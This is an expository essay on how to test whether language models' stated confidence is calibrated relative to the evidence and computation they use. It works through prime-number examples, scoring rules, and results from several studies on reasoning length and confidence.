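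Two testers could use the same fixed documents and still test quite different systems, because the search tools and the model's reasoning effort can vary. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an agent searches the BrowseComp-Plus collection with terminal commands and no search index. Chen and colleagues found that the open model gpt-oss-20B, using the Qwen3 retriever, made about two searches per question at low reasoning effort and 24 at high effort.

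For testing calibration, the choice of questions may be a bigger limitation than the size of the collection. Chen and colleagues kept a question only if the documents were enough to answer it, and the larger version in *CORE* applies a similar rule. People using a live assistant sometimes ask about things that no page covers, and neither collection tests whether a system has low confidence in its answers to such questions, as a well-calibrated system should.

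## The case for tying confidence to a stated amount of evidence and computation

Supporters of scoring each evidence state separately ask testers to state, for each score, what evidence the model had seen and how much computation it had done by that point. A model that has read only the question should often be less confident than the same model after it has read three relevant pages, and both levels of confidence can be right. Because a closed-book score and a score with search describe different evidence states, supporters think a good test should include scores for several states. They see no need to choose between testing a model alone and testing the system people use.

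Weather services already work this way, scoring forecasts for tomorrow separately from forecasts for next week. They don't count it as a mistake when Monday's forecast for Friday is less certain than Thursday's.

### Three calibrated answers about one number

Prime numbers make a good example because whether a number is prime doesn't depend on any outside fact. A model might be asked how confident it is that each of the whole numbers near one million that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 is prime. About one in 13.8 numbers of this size is prime, and all of these primes are among the 8 in every 30 numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The share of primes among those numbers is therefore (1/13.8) ÷ (8/30), or about 27%.

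A model that does no further work can give 27% for every number. It would then be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.271 × 0.729, or about 0.198.

If the model can reason a little longer, it can divide each number by 7, 11 and 13. About 28% of the numbers are divisible by at least one of these, and the model gives them a confidence of 0%. The other 72% include all the primes, so about 38% of them are prime, and the model gives each a confidence of 38%. It is again perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score falls to 0.719 × 0.377 × 0.623, or about 0.169. If it can run code, it can determine whether each number is prime, give only 0% or 100%, and reach a Brier score of 0.

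| | No further work | Division by 7, 11 and 13 | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,003 (prime) | 27% | 38% | 100% |
| 1,000,001 (101 × 9,901) | 27% | 38% | 0% |
| 1,000,013 (7 × 142,859) | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| ECE over all such numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score over all such numbers | 0.198 | 0.169 | 0 |
| AUROC over all such numbers | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

All three confidences for 1,000,003 come from calibrated methods, so we can't say which one is correct until we know how much work the model did. Extra work can also move a calibrated confidence away from the truth. The number 1,000,001 isn't prime, but finding that 7, 11 and 13 don't divide it raises the confidence that it is prime from 27% to 38%. The 38% is still the right figure for a model that has done no further work.

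Calibration error is zero in every column, so it doesn't show how much work the model did. The Brier score falls because the confidences better separate primes from other numbers.

### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will output when we know its program. The uncertainty is empirical when we don't know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss we didn't see. No amount of thinking will tell us how the coin landed. The uncertainty is logical when we know the input but haven't had time to work out what the program does with it, which we can do by thinking.

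A model's uncertainty about where Babbage was born is empirical, and search can reduce it, while its uncertainty about the square-root problem is logical.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Every true statement about a digit of π follows from the same axioms as 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be equally sure of both. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Good later called a probability that changes through calculation alone a "dynamic probability" and applied the idea to computer chess. A chess program's estimate of its winning chances changes as it examines more moves, even though the position stays the same.

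Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices are acceptable if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An algorithm that meets this condition learns to give about 10% to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, as long as no efficient method can predict the digit. Once the algorithm has the resources to compute the digit, the claim's probability goes to 0 or 1.

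The digits of π are fixed, and they look random only to someone who can't compute them. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define randomness relative to a reasoner's computational limits, which provides a precise foundation for tests that tie confidence to a stated amount of computation. However, they call their algorithm impractical, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Their work shows that confidence relative to computation is a coherent idea, but not that any language model has such confidence.

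They also give an example in which a good reasoner looks badly calibrated. Suppose a billion statements are all true if one distant digit of π is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't compute the digit should give each statement a probability of 50%, but either all or none of them will be true. A test of a language model could have the same problem on a smaller scale if fifty of its questions depended on one obscure document.

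### Does confidence move when the evidence changes?

An early experiment suggested that a model's confidence changes with the evidence it is given. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict from a question whether they would answer it correctly. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, a model with 52 billion parameters predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The figure rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, even though they had trained the model only on questions without sources. Across a larger set of trivia questions, adding a relevant article also raised the average predicted chance, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer was easier to find.

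They then gave the model hints on school-level mathematics problems. Its confidence rose as they showed it more of a correct worked solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer partly fooled the model, but they produced lower confidence than correct hints. Hints copied from a different problem reduced its confidence.

Confidence mostly moved in the right direction, but Kadavath and colleagues didn't compare the size of each change in confidence with the change in accuracy. If the Idaho article had raised the chance of a correct answer from 18% to 99%, a confidence of 78% would have been too low.

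Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, make this comparison. They take one question, show the model different subsets of the available evidence, and measure how often it answers correctly from each. The success probability p of a state is the chance that an answer the model generates from that state is right. The confidence c is the model's estimate of that chance before it answers. A model has evidence-state calibration if it meets two criteria:

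1. **Calibration.** Among all states to which the model gives confidence c, the average success probability is c.
2. **Evidence sensitivity.** Between any two states of the same question, confidence changes by as much as the success probability does.

A model can meet the first criterion and fail the second. Suppose it succeeds 20% of the time with only a patient's history and 80% of the time with the laboratory results as well. If it gives 50% confidence in both states, it is calibrated, because its average success over the two is 50%. But its confidence is 30 points too high without the results and 30 points too low with them, so its mean squared error relative to the success rates is 0.3², or 0.09. A doctor using the model couldn't tell from its confidence that the laboratory results made any difference to its accuracy.

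Li and colleagues prove that the mean squared error always splits into two parts. For a question with m states:

Mean squared error = (mean confidence − mean success)² + (1 / 2m²) × sum over ordered pairs of states of (change in confidence − change in success)²

To prove this, call c − p the error in each state. The average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The variance of any set of numbers is half the average squared difference between pairs of them, and the difference between the errors in two states is the change in confidence minus the change in success. For a whole test, the tester averages both parts over the questions, weighting each question by its number of states.

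In the medical example, the first part is zero because both means are 50%. The second part has two ordered pairs, one in each direction, each with a gap of 0.6. The squared gaps sum to 0.72, and dividing by 2 × 2² gives 0.09. If a model instead gave 40% and 100%, its confidence would rise by the correct 60 points but would be 20 points too high in both states, so all of its error of 0.04 would be in the first part.

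If a test has only one state per question, the second part is zero whatever the model does, so neither a closed-book test nor a test with full search can detect this kind of error on its own. This is the strongest technical reason for testing several states.

### What Li and colleagues found

Their experiments use two sets of clinical cases and one set of questions about Wikipedia. Every clinical state contains the patient's history, and some also include the physical examination, imaging or other tests. Each Wikipedia question requires three facts from three paragraphs. The researchers replaced missing paragraphs with related but unhelpful ones, so that the model couldn't judge a state by the number of paragraphs. Some states contain only unhelpful paragraphs, a case missing from BrowseComp-Plus, where the documents are always enough to answer the question.

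For each state, Li and colleagues sampled ten answers and used the share that were correct as the success rate. To measure confidence, they asked the model whether it had enough information to answer and read the probabilities of two replies, "A" for answering now and "S" for seeking more. They then trained a copy of the model to make this confidence match the success rates. For comparison, they trained another copy only on states with complete evidence.

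The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-9B, one of the four open models they tested. The Brier score here compares confidence with the success rate of each state, not with single right or wrong answers. The change correlation measures how closely changes in confidence follow changes in the success rate between states of the same question, and its best possible value is 1.

| Questions | Measure | Untrained | Trained on complete evidence only | Trained on all states |
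|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions (MIMIC) | Brier score | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| | Change correlation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Medical exam cases (MedQA) | Brier score | 0.268 | 0.131 | 0.107 |
| | Change correlation | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Wikipedia questions (MuSiQue) | Brier score | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.078 |
| | Change correlation | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Training on all states gave the best result in every row. But on the exam cases and the Wikipedia questions, training on complete evidence alone gave more than four-fifths of the improvement in Brier score. Much of the original error was apparently in the general level of confidence, which one state per question was enough to correct. The states with partial evidence helped more with the change correlation, and on the emergency admissions they accounted for the whole improvement. Even after training, changes in confidence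 were only weakly correlated with changes in success.

One of the Wikipedia questions asks who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. A model has to work out that the religion is Islam, then that the first convert was Ali, then whom Ali appointed. On questions of this type, the model succeeded 6% of the time when it had only the first two paragraphs, but its confidence before training was 71%. It treated each new fact as progress, although the first two are almost useless without the last. Training reduced its confidence to 16%.

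A clinical case shows the same problem. A two-day-old boy is vomiting bile and has passed no stool, and the correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray shows a blockage, but only a biopsy establishes the cause.

| Evidence shown | Success rate | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and physical examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
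| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

By this formula, the untrained model has a mean squared error of 0.255, of which 0.151 comes from being too confident on average and 0.104 from failing to follow the evidence. After training, the total is 0.022. The trained model is still overconfident when it has only the history, but a rule to order more tests whenever confidence is below 90% would now work. Under the same rule, the untrained model would have stopped at once.

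With the same prompt, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three sets of questions, while Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. So a tester can't correct these errors by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's confidence.

Other results give reason to doubt that such tests measure how well a model knows itself. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict the success of Kimi K2.6, and its predictions had Brier scores at least as good as Kimi's own on every set of questions. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier seen a hint of this when they compared two models on the questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A gave itself an average 46% chance of being right on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only model B got right. That difference is real but small, so model A seems to have based its predictions mostly on how hard the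 question looked.

Success still depends on which model answers. Given the same evidence, average success on the exam cases ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 71% for Kimi K2.6. A tester therefore has to name the model as well as the evidence, and measure the success rates again for each new model.

Good calibration in one set of states didn't carry over to another. After training on the exam cases, Qwen3.5-9B ranked the emergency admissions better than before (AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.75), but its Brier score on them worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. Training had shifted its confidence toward the lower success rate of the exam cases. This supports reporting results separately for each kind of question and evidence.

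Li and colleagues varied the evidence but switched off the models' extended reasoning throughout, so their experiments test only the evidence half of the idea. They also chose the evidence in advance, whereas an agent chooses its own searches and a search engine may return misleading pages. Testing many states also takes a lot of computation. The 80 Wikipedia test questions gave 600 states and 6,000 answers for each model. With six states per question and ten answers per state, a test as large as Humanity's Last Exam would need 150,000 answers.

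### One attempt or several

The right confidence depends on how many attempts a model gets, even when the evidence stays the same. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in four attempts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The correct confidence is therefore 30% with a budget of one attempt and 76% with a budget of four.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a confidence can refer to. Response calibration concerns a particular answer the model has already given. Capability calibration concerns the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of its answers that would be correct if it answered many times.

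The capability Brier score provably equals the average response Brier score minus the average variance of correctness. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability μ, this variance is μ(1 − μ).

In the medical example, the success rates are 20% and 80%, so the variance is 0.16 in both states. A model that gives 50% in both has an average response score of 0.25, and subtracting the variance leaves the capability score of 0.09 calculated above. A model that gives the true rates has a capability score of 0, but its response score is still 0.16 because nobody can know in advance which of its attempts will succeed.

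Two models can get different Brier scores even when their confidence is equally accurate. Suppose one model always solves half the questions in a test and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each question. Both are 50% accurate. If both give their exact chance of success before answering, the first has an ordinary Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. The second scores worse only because its answers are less predictable.

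Yang and colleagues tested whether each kind of confidence could predict pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They compared three predictors on 500 competition mathematics problems. The first used the measured expected accuracy, and the second used whether a single sampled answer was right. The third was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input before the model answers. The table gives the mean squared error for Qwen3-8B.

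| Predictor | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured expected accuracy | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Correctness of one answer | 0.054 | 0.088 | 0.125 | 0.154 |
| Probe | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.013 |

The first row is almost perfect by construction, since it uses expected accuracy measured from the model's own repeated answers. The second row shows the error that comes from relying on a single attempt. If a model with a 30% chance of success fails once, this method predicts that it will fail however often it tries. The probe is the only practical predictor of the three, and it beat the second at every number of attempts. It probably improved at 64 attempts partly because the model then solves most of the problems, which makes the result easier to predict.

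Such forecasts also help to divide a fixed number of attempts among many questions. A second attempt adds 21 percentage points (0.7 × 0.3) to the chance of solving a problem if each attempt has a 30% chance of success, but only 9 points if each has a 90% chance. Yang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence was about as useful as the probe for dividing attempts, and that both worked better than giving every question the same number.

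Stated confidence was much less reliable for some other models. On a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B's stated chance of success had a capability Brier score of 0.467, worse than the 0.311 that choosing numbers at random would have given.

Testers don't need to treat every detail of a setting as a separate state. When Yang and colleagues reduced the sampling temperature to half and then a quarter of the recommended value, average accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points in nine combinations of model and test. The ranking of the confidence methods also stayed mostly the same.

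Which of the two kinds of calibration is better depends on when someone needs the confidence. A person checking an answer that a model has already written wants to know whether that answer is right. An agent deciding whether to start a long task needs an estimate before it begins, so expected success is the better target.

### Scoring every budget and threshold

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) applied a similar idea to reasoning length in *Is That Your Final Answer?* They gave two open models, DeepSeek R1-32B and s1-32B, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. They set budgets from 500 to 8,000 reasoning tokens in steps of 100. If a model started to finish early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached the limit, they made it answer.

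Jurayj and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the probability of its answer's tokens, and let the model answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold of 0, 50% or 95%. With 76 budgets and three thresholds, each model had 228 results, which they plotted as a surface instead of reporting a single accuracy.

As the token budget grew, accuracy rose when there was no confidence threshold, but with a high threshold, accuracy on the answered questions sometimes fell. The model answered only a few questions at small budgets and became confident enough to attempt more with more tokens, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean it became worse. For this reason, the researchers warn that accuracies at different combinations of budget and threshold are not directly comparable.

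To make them comparable, they give each result a utility. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 0 points under "Exam Odds", 1 under "Jeopardy Odds" and 20 under "High-Stakes Odds". If the penalty for a wrong answer is L, a perfectly calibrated model should answer when its confidence is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 95% for a penalty of 20.

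R1-32B and s1-32B improved with longer reasoning at about the same rate under Exam Odds with no threshold, but R1-32B did much better at large budgets under Jeopardy Odds with a 95% threshold. A test with one budget and no penalty would have missed this difference. The evidence is limited, since each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points and both models date from early 2025. But the method needs no extra questions, and the tester can calculate the utilities for any penalty from the same answers.

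### Staying calibrated by doing no work

If a test judges a model only against the work it has done, a model that does little work can score well. In the prime number example, a model that can run code might still give 27% for every number. Those answers are perfectly calibrated for a model that hasn't checked any of the numbers, but one line of code would settle each case. A user would reasonably object that the uncertainty was avoidable.

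Calibration error can't be used to answer this objection, since it is zero for all three methods. Supporters reply that a tester should use a proper score, such as the Brier score, and add a penalty for computation. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting their honest beliefs. The lazy model, which does no computation, then has an average penalty of 0.198, so it loses to any method that reduces the Brier score by more than the penalty for its computation.

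The table tests this reply using made-up penalties for computation, in Brier points. The three divisions together add 0.01, and running code adds either 0.05 or 0.25 per number. The last method runs code only on numbers that aren't divisible by 7, 11 or 13. Lower totals are better.

| Method | Brier score | Total if code costs 0.05 | Total if code costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further work | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
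| Division by 7, 11 and 13 | 0.169 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| Code on every number | 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| Division, then code where needed | 0 | 0.046 | 0.190 |

When the penalty for running code is small, the lazy model does worst, as predicted in the reply. When the penalty is large, the best method is to divide and stop at 38%, and running code on every number is worse than doing nothing. This seems right, because removing uncertainty is only worthwhile if it improves the score by more than the penalty for the check. But the ranking now depends on the size of the penalty, and there is no natural way to convert tokens into Brier points. Jurayj and colleagues acknowledge that their utilities don't account for computation at all. If testers publish the resources used alongside the score, readers can apply their own penalty.

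The choice of proper score also affects how much evidence a forecaster gathers. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) points out that every proper score rewards an honest forecast once it is formed, but not every one makes it worthwhile to gather costly information first. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) studies an expert who has to predict how a biased coin will land tomorrow and can pay for practice flips today. He derives an index of how precise the expert's forecast will be under each proper score, and finds the score that minimizes the expected error.

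In the prime number example, dividing by 7, 11 and 13 removes about 15% of the lazy model's Brier score and about 18% of its loss under the logarithmic score, another proper score. A tester who wanted to encourage quick partial checks would have a slight reason to prefer the logarithmic score here.

A partial check can leave a score based on decisions unchanged at some odds and raise it at others. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, and that it raises the value if it might change what the person decides. At Jeopardy Odds, the lazy model should answer "not prime" every time, with or without the three divisions, so it earns 0.46 points on average either way. At High-Stakes Odds, it should always decline and earn nothing without the divisions, but with them it can safely answer on 28% of the numbers and earn 0.28 points on average.

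The reply is harder to apply to rare events. If only 1% of the cases in a test are dangerous, a model that gives 1% to every case has a Brier score of about 0.01. If using a check adds more than 0.01 per case to the model's loss, the check will look wasteful, even if missing a dangerous case would be a disaster. The tester has to make the penalty for errors reflect the harm they would do, as High-Stakes Odds does.

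A penalty also changes a model's behaviour only if the developer trains the model on it or the prompt explains it. Otherwise, it only lowers the ranking of a model that stops early. Jurayj and colleagues forced the model to use its whole budget, which prevents it from stopping at once but doesn't ensure that it uses the tokens for a useful check.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a model underuses its budget without penalizing computation. They consider calibration alone a weak property, because a reasoner whose 80% claims come true too rarely can compensate by also giving 80% to claims it is sure of. They instead require that no efficient method can find a predictable bias in the probabilities. A tester could adapt this by asking whether any method within the model's budget can identify a group of questions on which the model's confidence is wrong on average.

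Suppose the budget allows only division by 7, 11 and 13. The model that skips the divisions fails this test, because it gives 27% to numbers divisible by 7, none of which are prime. The model that does the divisions passes, even though it gives 38% to 1,000,001, because revealing that mistake takes a division outside the budget, such as division by 101. If the budget also allows code, only answers of 0% and 100% can pass. In practice, a tester can try only a limited list of checks, and for most questions about the world it is much harder than in arithmetic to tell which quick check would have settled the answer.

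## Does longer reasoning make stated confidence more reliable?

In the prime number example, every extra division removed some uncertainty, but a language model's extra reasoning may not. The model may find an answer it had overlooked, or it may only add arguments for a mistake it made in its first sentence of reasoning. A tester choosing a reasoning effort needs to know which usually happens.

Studies disagree on whether longer reasoning makes stated confidence more reliable. The best evidence suggests that a few hundred tokens of reasoning make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning tends to raise confidence whether or not it improves accuracy, so it seems to lower calibration error mostly when the model also becomes more accurate.

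### Experiments in which reasoning helped

Podolak and Verma gave an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 270 questions from five public datasets, including 126 about facts and 134 about mathematics. Like Jurayj and colleagues, they controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off or adding "Wait," to prolong it.

Increasing reasoning from none to between 100 and 500 tokens raised accuracy from 41% to 63% and AUROC from 0.56 to 0.80. The model's average confidence stayed at about 95% on right answers but fell to about 80% on wrong ones. The table shows results separately for the two main kinds of question.

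| Questions | Reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | none | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | about 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | none | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | about 200 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |

Reasoning barely changed accuracy on the factual questions, so better answers can't explain the higher AUROC. Instead, the model's confidence became a better guide to which answers were wrong. With 126 questions, the sampling error on the difference is roughly 0.06, so the 0.18 increase in AUROC is unlikely to be due to chance.

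Podolak and Verma think this happens because reasoning brings up alternative answers. If a model writes down both Cambridge and London while it works on the Babbage question, it has a reason to be less confident, which it would not have if it answered immediately. To test the idea, they showed only the reasoning text to a second model and had it predict the answer and the confidence. The second model's confidence was about as reliable as DeepSeek's own.

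They conclude that the model has no hidden sense of uncertainty, and that its stated confidence only summarizes the alternatives in its reasoning. Their data don't fully support this. Even without reasoning, the AUROC on factual questions was 0.66, which is better than guessing, and Kadavath and colleagues had trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would succeed. DeepSeek's developers also trained this model to reason before answering, so answering at once is unnatural for it. A model trained to answer directly might do better than 0.56.

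The model was still badly overconfident after its AUROC improved. It got 63% of answers right, and its confidence was about 95% on those and about 80% on the wrong ones. Its average confidence was therefore about 89%, some 26 points above its accuracy. A user could have learned to distrust answers given at 80% confidence, but would have been misled by reading 80% as the chance that the answer was right.

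GPT-5, a larger commercial model, gave a similar result. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, ran it on the factual questions of SimpleQA at two effort levels. It used no reasoning tokens at the "minimal" level and about 1,000 per question at the default level. These are OpenAI's own settings, so the test didn't require interrupting the model or inserting words into its reasoning.

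Tao and colleagues measured two kinds of confidence: a number the model gave from 0 to 100, and the confidence expressed by its wording, such as "I believe" or "it might have been". A small program trained on people's ratings turned the wording into a number. Reasoning improved both kinds. But part of the improvement in ECE could have another cause, because the study left out questions the model declined to answer. If reasoning led GPT-5 to decline more of the questions it would have got wrong, its ECE could fall without any change in its confidence on the rest.

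### Experiments that reported harm

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports the most striking negative result. The researchers took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which marks many findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to supply them, with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

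They measured bias by scoring the labels from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high" and comparing the model's average with the experts'. Gemini's overconfidence rose from 6% without thinking to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. They repeated the test on substances that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that each causes cancer, and overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

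These figures concern the experts' confidence in a scientific statement, not a model's confidence in its own answer, which is the sense used so far. The researchers never asked Gemini how likely its own label was to be right. Suppose a model labels every statement "very high" and gives each label a 10% chance of being correct. If experts gave that label to 10% of the statements, the model is perfectly calibrated about its own answers, even though its labels are heavily biased. A model could also have no bias on average but be far too confident in each label.

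Gemini overstated the strength of the evidence for climate findings more when it was given more thinking, which still matters to someone who asks an assistant how well established a finding is. But this is a factual error, like overestimating a city's population, and it can't be compared with a change in ECE or AUROC. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration, which is a much broader claim than their experiment can support.

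Gemini's accuracy at this task didn't follow a simple pattern.

| Thinking budget | Accuracy on climate statements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| Best budget, between 64 and 192 tokens | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens | 41.7% |

The test set had only 300 statements, so each of these figures has a margin of error of five to six points. The early gain of ten statements could easily be noise. The later fall of 28 is harder to dismiss, although the researchers picked the highest and lowest points after trying many budgets. On the cancer classifications, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% once the model began to think, and was still 62.2% at the largest budget. Letting the model search helped far more than any amount of thinking.

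Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, also argue that reasoning can induce overconfidence. They wrote 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb out of a 10-metre well if it climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 each night. They gave these to the small open model Llama-3.1-8B under four instructions, ranging from answering directly to trying several approaches and checking the work. They set no token limits, so only the wording of the prompt set the reasoning budget. They also tested a larger Llama model, but only without reasoning.

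Their explanation is that a model settles on an answer early and then writes reasoning to fit it. In their mathematical version, the model picks a hypothesis at the start, and each further token is more likely to support it than to contradict it. Confidence therefore grows with length, while the chance of being right stays the same. They acknowledge that real models can switch answers partway through.

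Their results don't fit this account well. The table gives their figures in percentage points, with average confidence worked out from the other columns.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1 | 95.4 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2 | 98.1 | 24.9 | 10.4 |
| Step by step | 65.3 | 98.9 | 33.6 | 5.0 |
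| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9 | 98.4 | 24.5 | 1.5 |

The last two columns contradict each other unless they come from different sets of answers. ECE averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, ignoring its direction, so it can't be smaller than the overall difference between average confidence and accuracy. A model that is 24.5 points overconfident therefore can't have an ECE of 1.5.

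If the accuracy and overconfidence figures are right, asking for the most reasoning raised accuracy by 28 points and confidence by 3, which halved the model's overconfidence. That is the opposite of what the title suggests. But the figures are uncertain, because only 42% of the responses contained a usable answer and confidence. The researchers warn that the model may be more likely to give an unusable response when it is unsure, and that the share of usable responses may differ between instructions. They call their results "preliminary evidence", which is too strong a description of the ECE figures.

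### A study that found both

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most informative results in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For o3-mini, they used OpenAI's effort levels. For Claude, they estimated how many tokens each level corresponded to and set the thinking budget to that number. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 and had no internet access.

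According to the abstract, reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". The section that reports the experiment gives a different summary: "deeper reasoning results in higher accuracies and better calibration" on average. The effect varied between sets of questions:

| Questions | Accuracy, low to high effort | ECE, low to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | up 10.8% | down 5.5% |
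| StrategyQA (questions that need several steps) | little change | little change |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | up slightly | up by much more than accuracy |

More reasoning seems to have raised the models' average confidence on both GPQA and SimpleQA, but only on GPQA's science questions did accuracy rise enough to justify the increase. For a model that is overconfident at every level of confidence, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. If the GPQA changes are in percentage points, accuracy rose by 10.8 and ECE fell by 5.5, so average confidence must have risen by about 5 points. Confidence must have risen on SimpleQA too, but accuracy there hardly changed.

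This makes sense because a model can work out many science problems from what it already knows, but not obscure facts. If it doesn't remember when a minor prize was awarded, thinking for longer helps little.

The abstract draws on a further analysis of the questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels. On these, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. Since accuracy on these questions is zero, ECE equals average confidence, so the models became more confident in wrong answers. But the analysis leaves out every case in which reasoning found the right answer. To judge the effect on a user, we would also need to know how much confidence in right answers rose.

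The abstract has some broader support. Across all five sets of questions, Mei and colleagues found that as effort increased, models gave more answers with over 85% confidence, and answers with 90% to 95% confidence became less accurate. High effort also made the models break the required answer format more often, especially on science questions with many equations, so the high-effort scores may leave out some of the harder questions.

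On SimpleQA, Mei and colleagues found that calibration got worse with more reasoning, whereas Tao and colleagues found that it got better. The two studies tested different models and compared different amounts of reasoning. Tao's comparison starts from no reasoning, while Mei's starts from low effort, at which the models already reason. A model might consider alternatives in the first few hundred tokens and mostly defend its choice after that. But Podolak and Verma found that AUROC on their factual questions kept improving as they added tokens, which counts against this explanation.

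### When one score improves and another gets worse

Podolak and Verma report AUROC, while Mei and colleagues report ECE, so their results on factual questions could both be true of the same answers. In this invented example, a model answers four of ten factual questions correctly, and reasoning changes only its confidence.

| | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
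|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 80% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Long reasoning | 98% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

Longer reasoning worsened ECE and the Brier score but raised AUROC from chance level to perfect. A user could catch all six mistakes after long reasoning by checking every answer with less than 90% confidence, whereas no threshold would separate mistakes from correct answers after short reasoning.

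Poor calibration of this kind is also easier to correct. A tester with enough similar questions could learn that 98% from this model means it is almost certainly right and 85% means it is almost certainly wrong, and adjust the numbers. No adjustment can separate right answers from wrong ones when every answer has the same confidence. However, short reasoning is better for anyone who has to act on the stated numbers as they are, so people could reasonably disagree about whether longer reasoning helped.

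### Assigned length and chosen length

Phan and colleagues found that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam fell beyond about 16,000 tokens. The models set their own reasoning length on each question, and it was probably longest on the questions that were hardest for them, so the fall may reflect harder questions rather than harm from too much reasoning.

This can be misleading. In an invented example, a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the table lists accuracy followed by average confidence.

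| | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 80% right, 85% confident | 82% right, 86% confident |
| Hard questions | 10% right, 45% confident | 30% right, 50% confident |

A model that chooses how long to reason might spend 2,000 tokens on easy questions and 20,000 on hard ones. Suppose its answers are right 80% of the time with 5 points of overconfidence after short reasoning, and 30% of the time with 20 points of overconfidence after long reasoning. Longer reasoning would then appear to make the model much more overconfident, although the questions that received it were also harder.

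If the tester instead has the model answer every question at both lengths, accuracy rises from 45% with shorter reasoning to 56% with longer reasoning, and average overconfidence falls from 20 points to 12. Longer reasoning helps on both kinds of question, and it looked harmful only because the model chose it for the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

Effort levels fall between these two cases, because the tester chooses the level but not the number of tokens. Comparing high effort with low effort is fair if every question appears at both levels. Comparing long answers with short ones within a level has the same problem as Humanity's Last Exam. Assigned budgets also need checking, because models don't always use the amount of reasoning requested.

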